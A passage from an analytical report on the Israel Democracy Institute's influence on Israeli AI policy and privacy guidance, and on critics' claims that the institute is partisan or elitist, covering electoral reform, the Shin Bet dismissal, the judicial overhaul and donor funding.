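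The table compares the institute's main requests with the policy that followed in December 2023, using the official English summary, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, 2023).

| The institute's request | Final policy | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI law, combined with rules for each sector | Sector rules preferred; the government should reassess the need for a general law periodically | Contrary outcome |
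| Binding rules, with voluntary ones only as a step towards them | Voluntary tools preferred where possible; the ethical principles are not binding | Contrary outcome |
| At least the bans in the EU draft, such as social scoring by public authorities | No list of banned uses in the summary | Contrary outcome |
| Rules for government as well as companies | Private sector only; a separate policy for government to follow | Contrary outcome |
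| The Ministry of Justice to lead on legislation | The Ministry of Innovation chairs the steering committee, with Justice as a partner | Contrary outcome |
| Recognition that protecting rights can also help innovation | The two goals described as "mutually complementary" | Matching outcome |

The ministry's draft, written before anyone replied, rejected a general law only "at this stage", which left room to reconsider. The periodic reassessment was therefore not necessarily a concession to the institute.

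As for the last row, Shwartz Altshuler and her co-authors had complained that the draft treated innovation and rights as rivals, and argued that clear rules would help companies know what they could safely build. The final policy is closer to their view. However, the Tachlith Institute and the Federmann Center had also written in their joint reply that human rights and innovation go "hand in hand", so the ministry could have taken the point from either submission, or from neither.

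The two replies also show that critics of the draft disagreed on a remedy. Tachlith and Federmann opposed the general AI law that the institute wanted, though someone from Federmann also signed the institute's submission. An official who preferred to leave AI to existing regulators could cite that disagreement.

Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology mentions "extensive consultations" with civil society, universities and companies. But the English summary doesn't name the institute or list the comments that changed the text, so this is not evidence of the institute's influence.

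The government has continued to work on individual sectors separately. In December 2025 an official team published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (Israel's inter-ministerial team on AI in the financial sector, 2025). Whether the institute helped to shape the AI bills and national plans of 2025 and 2026 remains an open question.

### The Privacy Protection Authority's AI guidance

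On 28 April 2025 Israel's Privacy Protection Authority published draft guidance, *Application of the Privacy Protection Law to Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). According to Ravia and Hammer (2025), in *Israel: New Draft Guidelines on the Application of Privacy Law to AI*, the draft's approach is that existing law applies at every stage of developing and using AI, including to information that a system generates about people.

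The institute had asked for binding AI rules in 2022, but in a letter on 3 August 2025 it told the Authority that parts of the draft went beyond the law (Israel Democracy Institute, 2025). Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler, who signed the letter, agreed that AI needed privacy rules but argued that the Authority was trying to make changes that only the Knesset could make.

One dispute was about the law's database threshold, because an AI model is not necessarily a database. Training produces a mathematical representation of patterns, which may or may not contain information about an identifiable person. The researchers also doubted that every inference a system draws counts as personal information. They asked the Authority to distinguish between training a model, the model itself and its later use, and to set stricter expectations for riskier systems. For example, a hospital system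 that prioritizes patients needs more scrutiny than a system that predicts a shop's stock needs.

Consent was the more serious problem. Under the draft, developers could not assume that people who post about themselves online have agreed to let AI systems use the information. Websites would also have to act against unlawful scraping, the automated copying of their content. The institute's researchers warned that these rules could make consent almost impossible to obtain and paralyse AI development in Israel. Foreign companies might leave Israeli data out of their training, which would make their models less accurate about Israelis. Social media platforms could gain even tighter control over their users' data. According to the letter, the Constitution Committee discussed scraping several times while preparing Amendment 13 and never agreed to the Authority's interpretation.

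A strict test for consent mattered more in Israel than in Europe because the Knesset had not added the other legal bases the institute wanted. In the letter, the researchers asked for them again, along with a right to withdraw consent.

Aridor Hershkovitz still described the guidance as a draft in a March 2026 study of the privacy reform, so the letter's effect cannot be judged without the final text. If the Authority narrows its position on consent, that alone will not show that the institute persuaded it, because AI companies have strong reasons to ask for the same change.

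## Is the institute elite or partisan, as its critics say?

Critics on the right accuse the institute of working for one political camp. A related argument is that an old establishment, which can no longer win elections, keeps its power through courts and other unelected bodies. Neither charge began with technology law, but a minister or committee chair who believes them has a reason to discount the institute's advice on privacy or AI.

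The fullest attack comes from Haim Ramon, who spent 22 years in the Knesset, mostly for Labor, and served as a minister under four prime ministers. In *How the Israel Democracy Institute abandoned both Israel and democracy*, an opinion article for the news service JNS, he argues that the institute cares mainly about whether a policy hurts Netanyahu. Jesse Ferris, the institute's vice president of strategy, called it "doggedly nonpartisan" in his late 2025 JNS reply, *Strengthening democracy and defending the Jewish state*. Ramon's strongest evidence is two alleged reversals by the institute, which readers can check against its older papers.

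### The stability proposals

Ramon writes that before the November 2022 election, the institute proposed making it much harder for the Knesset to dismiss a government and call new elections. He says the institute expected the centrist defence minister, Benny Gantz, to form the next government and wanted to protect him. After Netanyahu won, by Ramon's account, the institute dropped the plan and argued for a stronger Knesset instead.

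The main proposals were much older than that. *Reforming Israel's Political System*, by Plesner and Rahat, set out a plan that the institute had sent to politicians before the 2015 election, when Netanyahu was prime minister. The head of the largest party would become prime minister without a confirming vote in the Knesset, and a government would no longer fall if it failed to pass a budget. The Knesset could still replace a government if 61 of its 120 members backed an alternative. Plesner and Rahat disagreed about whether 61 members should also keep the power to call early elections. If the Knesset lost that power, they wrote, it should get stronger oversight of the government in return.

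Ferris says these ideas came out of talks with Netanyahu, who promised to adopt a version of them and then gave way to the ultra-Orthodox parties. Hoffman's Jerusalem Post report, *Jerusalem think tank urges Netanyahu to follow through on electoral reform promise*, supports part of this account, describing how the institute pressed him to keep his word. Netanyahu was prime minister when Plesner, Rahat and Assaf Shapira returned to the system of government before the April 2019 election, and when the Israel Democracy Institute's *How Can We Escape the Merry-go Round of More and More* made a similar case around the fourth election in 2021.

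The 2015 plan would also have been a poor way to help Gantz. Likud won the most seats in 2021 and 2022, so the plan's rule about the largest party would have made Netanyahu prime minister both times. Gantz's own plan, which The Jewish Press (2022) described through a Likud activist's objections, would have required 70 votes to dissolve the Knesset but forced an election whenever the Knesset failed to pass a budget. The institute did not want a failure to pass a budget to force an election.

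Ramon has a better case about what happened after the election. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Completing Israel's Constitutional Process* (May 2023) proposed larger professional staffs for Knesset committees and a bigger budget for the Knesset's research centre, but left out the stability measures. Ferris says the institute never abandoned them, and its *Political Reform Program* page still describes restoring stability as the programme's focus. But for 2025 the institute chose to highlight a different electoral reform, which would let voters influence the order of candidates on party lists.

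So the institute did not invent the plan for Gantz, but it seems to have promoted the plan less once Netanyahu returned. Partisanship could explain that, but so could the new government's effort to weaken the courts, which gave anyone worried about executive power a reason to change priorities.

### Control of the Shin Bet

In March 2025 Netanyahu's government voted to dismiss Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet, and the institute objected. Ramon says the institute had argued for direct ministerial control of the service in 1997 and 1998, while the Shin Bet law was in preparation, and again in 2021, when Naftali Bennett's government appointed a new head.

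The institute's early paper on the law only partly supports him. In *The General Security Services Bill*, Zimmerman wanted a minister who knew what the service was doing and was legally responsible for it. He cited a Canadian inquiry that found security officers had misled their ministers and the ministers had preferred not to know. But he also warned that a government with too much control could exploit the service for political ends. The remedies he listed from other countries included a role for the opposition in oversight and an explicit ban on promoting any party's interests.

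The Israel Democracy Institute's later position is compatible with this. Its 2025 column *Politicization of the Shin Bet is Dangerous to Israel's Security* argued that the head of the Shin Bet has "a degree of independence from any prime minister". It accepted that the government may dismiss him, though sparingly and for professional reasons. The institute's *The Prime Minister's Decision to Pursue the Dismissal of the Head* explains that the main objection was a conflict of interest, because the Shin Bet was investigating people in Netanyahu's office over leaked documents and alleged payments from Qatar.

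The High Court later ruled the dismissal unlawful. According to JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court rules firing of security agency chief 'unlawful'*, the judges criticised its "thin and shaky factual foundation" and the government's failure to consult the committee on senior appointments. The ruling will not persuade Ramon, who thinks the court already has too much power, but it shows that the institute had a serious legal argument.

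The institute did shift its emphasis from the Shin Bet hiding things from ministers to ministers misusing the Shin Bet. Ferris does not answer this charge. But in January 2024 the institute told the Prime Minister's Office that legislation had to regulate the Shin Bet's activities in order to restrain the service.

### How it treated the other side

The Israel Democracy Institute sometimes criticized the Bennett-Lapid government of 2021 and 2022, which suggests that it doesn't oppose only Netanyahu. In July 2021 it told Bennett's ministers not to put a large reform of regulation into the Arrangements Law, a package of economic measures that the Knesset passes alongside the budget. It made the same general demand in its 2023 constitutional proposal, when Netanyahu was back in office. In January 2022, when Likud led the opposition, the institute defended the opposition's right to challenge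 the government.

That June, a bill came before Bennett's ministers that would lower the share of votes a party needs to enter the Knesset from 3.25% to 2%. The Israel Democracy Institute objected that changing the threshold just before an election would set a precedent for adjusting the rules to suit the majority.

These documents count against the claim that Netanyahu's interests decide every position the institute takes. They don't show that it was equally critical of both governments, and its language about Netanyahu's last government was far harsher. In *A Review of the Main Steps to Weaken Democracy in Israel*, Thon Ashkenazy and Benvenisty (2026) counted seven laws passed in 2025 that they believed undermined democracy. The institute's *Four Comments on the Decision to Dismiss the Head* (2025) compared the government's methods to those used in Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela and Poland.

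### The 2023 judicial overhaul

Much of the institute's partisan reputation comes from its campaign against the judicial overhaul, which Justice Minister Yariv Levin announced on 4 January 2023. The government wanted more political control over how judges are chosen and less power for the courts to overturn laws. On 8 March the institute wrote to Levin and to Simcha Rothman, chair of the Constitution Committee, that their bills endangered the basis of Israel's democratic system. It also took out a large advertisement in the newspaper Haaretz. Ramon calls the advertisement deceitful and argues that many of the changes would have been ordinary in other democracies.

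Ferris replies that the danger lay in the combination. A coalition could have gained control of all three branches of government in a country without a constitution or a bill of rights, and he says Levin later admitted as much. The institute also proposed an alternative and helped with President Isaac Herzog's attempt at a compromise. Under its May 2023 plan, only the Supreme Court could strike down laws, with at least 11 judges sitting, and changing a Basic Law would take about 80 votes. (Basic Laws are Israel's nearest equivalent to a constitution.)

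In that plan, the institute also suggested considering whether to split the attorney general's job between a government legal adviser and a state prosecutor, a detail Ramon does not mention. Yet in their 2026 review, Thon Ashkenazy and Benvenisty listed the coalition's bills to split those powers among the attacks on the rule of law. The institute had wanted two independent offices, so it could consistently support one kind of split and oppose another, but a coalition politician could fairly ask it to explain the difference.

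Even a principled position on the courts will look partisan in Israel. In the institute's October 2025 poll of Jewish Israelis, 87% of those on the left thought it was wrong to advance the judicial overhaul at that time, compared with 34% of those on the right.

Ramon also notes that two senior fellows, Yuval Shany and Mordechai Kremnitzer, sat on the board of B'Tselem, a human rights group that accuses Israel of apartheid. He says none of the 40 or so speakers at the institute's conference on threats to democracy was a conservative. Ferris answers that the institute's three top managers are a conservative, a centrist and a liberal, and that the head of its international law team helped defend Israel against the genocide case at The Hague. The institute's board includes Eli Groner, who ran the Prime Minister's Office under Netanyahu, and the honorary chair is Reuven Rivlin, a former president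 from Likud. Ramon may be right that the legal scholars lean left, but the leadership is more mixed than he suggests.

### The argument about an old elite

Levanoni makes the elite argument clearly in *The old elite vs. judicial reform*. He writes that the typical Israeli voter has become more traditional and nationalist and has moved towards Likud, so an older, more secular elite struggles to win elections. In his account, that elite's best strategy is to keep elected governments out of appointments to the courts, the prosecution, the universities and the public broadcaster, so that its friends continue to run them. It can then try to give those bodies as much power over the government as possible, and defend all this as professionalism.

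Levanoni does not mention the institute or think tanks in general, but Ramon accuses the institute of confusing democracy with rule by judges and "insulated bureaucrats".

Some of the institute's proposals fit its critics' description. In 2023 it proposed that judges and lawyers hold a majority on the committee that selects lower-court judges, and that Supreme Court appointments require broad agreement among the coalition, the opposition and the judiciary. It also argued that a professional search committee should choose the head of the civil service, and it says the High Court cited its research three times in a September 2025 ruling on the subject. Four of the 12 members of its international advisory board are current or former judges, including Dorit Beinisch, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court.

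Other proposals would strengthen elected politicians or voters. The 2015 plan would have given prime ministers more security, and the plan for party lists would take some power from party leaders and committees. The institute also wants the judicial selection committee to consider diversity and fair representation. The elite argument therefore reasonably describes where the institute wants professionals to have a veto, but it doesn't establish that the institute's purpose is to protect a social group. To show that, a critic would need evidence about who gets the jobs under the institute's rules and who would get them otherwise.

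The dispute about the institute's political identity is at least a decade older than the overhaul. According to Ramon, the institute sought a site in 2013 in a new government compound reserved for national apolitical bodies, but many people ridiculed its claim to be apolitical, and it did not get the site. Ramon does not say who made the decision or why, and Ferris does not discuss the episode. It suggests that some people already saw the institute as left-wing, only four years after the state gave it the Israel Prize.

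### Donors and the comparison with Kohelet

Ramon says the institute received more than 56 million shekels from foreign donors in 2024, nearly 85% of its income, which implies a total of about 66 million shekels. These figures could be checked against the institute's 2024 financial filings, but not against its 2025 report, which covers a different year, excludes multi-year projects and does not separate foreign money from Israeli money. A high foreign share is plausible, since 13 of the 16 donors in the top four tiers of the institute's donor list are American.

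It is much less clear that this money pulls the institute to the left. The only donor in the top tier is the Marcus Foundation, which Ramon himself describes as right-leaning and strongly Zionist. He concludes that the institute drifted away from its donors' views, so even by his account they are not paying for its politics. The named donors and partners include two Israeli ministries but no foreign government. The institute also reports winning 11 government tenders and other competitive bids in 2025.

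The Kohelet Policy Forum, a conservative think tank, takes a stricter line on public money than the institute. In *Improving the Accountability and Stability of Israel's Political System* (Diskin and Navon, 2017), it says that it is non-partisan, relies on private donations and accepts no funds from any government. The two organisations otherwise work in similar ways. Both have tried to shape the rules on no-confidence votes, the electoral threshold and the number of ministers. Kohelet's paper on these rules, written by Abraham Diskin and Yitzhak Klein in September 2013, is now among the Knesset's committee documents.

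In 2023 a columnist for Israel Hayom complained that people called only Kohelet illegitimate for this kind of lobbying. On a visit to Kohelet, the columnist had heard its researchers disagree with one another. Its chief economist, Michael Sarel, opposed the overhaul as it then stood, and a colleague rejected his views on the ultra-Orthodox. To the columnist, the institute seemed to have "only one overarching paradigm" that all its scholars supported.

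The complaint about double standards is fair when it comes to lobbying. Sending papers to Knesset members is normal, and the columnist had seen the left-wing Berl Katznelson Foundation do the same. Opponents of the overhaul treated Kohelet differently mainly because they saw it as the plan's author. The charge of uniformity is weaker, because Plesner and Rahat published their disagreement in the 2015 plan, and Ferris says some colleagues still hold the minority view. The columnist describes no comparable visit to the institute.

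The institute also has critics on the left, although the evidence comes mostly from Ferris. He says they call it conservative because of figures such as Marcus, Shultz and Rivlin. Anti-government protesters broke into one of its economic conferences because the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, was speaking, and secular Israelis accused another conference of favouring the Orthodox. Technology lawyers and rival policy bodies have disagreed with the institute on issues such as the time limit for privacy lawsuits and the need for a general AI law. Those disputes were about cost and legal design, and did not follow party lines.

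### Does this reach the technology work?

Ramon's article does not mention privacy law or AI. Rothman's handling of Amendment 13 is the best evidence that the dispute did not extend to privacy. Less than nine months after telling him that his judicial bills endangered democracy, the institute was sending him detailed advice on personal data, and he let its researcher argue her points in committee.

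The argument that the institute is elite and wants to move power from politicians to professionals also fits its technology work poorly. In 2025 the institute's researchers told the Privacy Protection Authority, an unelected regulator, that parts of its AI guidance needed the Knesset's approval.

Other technology subjects are closer to the fight over the courts. The digital programme is part of the centre that Thon Ashkenazy directs, and Ramon attacks her by name. The programme gave legal opinions on the broadcasting bill, which she calls a threat to independent news in her review. In its column on Bar's dismissal, the institute used the Shin Bet's phone tracking during Covid to show how dangerous a politicised service could be. Advice on broadcasting, surveillance or election propaganda may therefore draw more suspicion than advice on how long a company can keep data.

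A partisan reputation could also have reduced the institute's access to ministers, since a minister who distrusts it may not call, which leaves no record. An Israel Hayom columnist described this happening to Kohelet, writing that Knesset members became afraid to work with it even on economic questions unrelated to the courts. The institute still appeared often before committees, but members may have stopped listening to it.

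Amendment 13 may also have been an unusually easy case, because privacy was not a party issue and few politicians took part. The institute has also kept good relations with officials, and in 2025 the Central Bureau of Statistics appointed institute experts to several professional committees. Such contacts may protect the institute's technology work from hostile politicians, but they also give critics like Levanoni an example of professionals listening to each other. A friendlier Knesset could also create a problem if right-wing members came to see the institute's privacy proposals as part of the new majority's programme.
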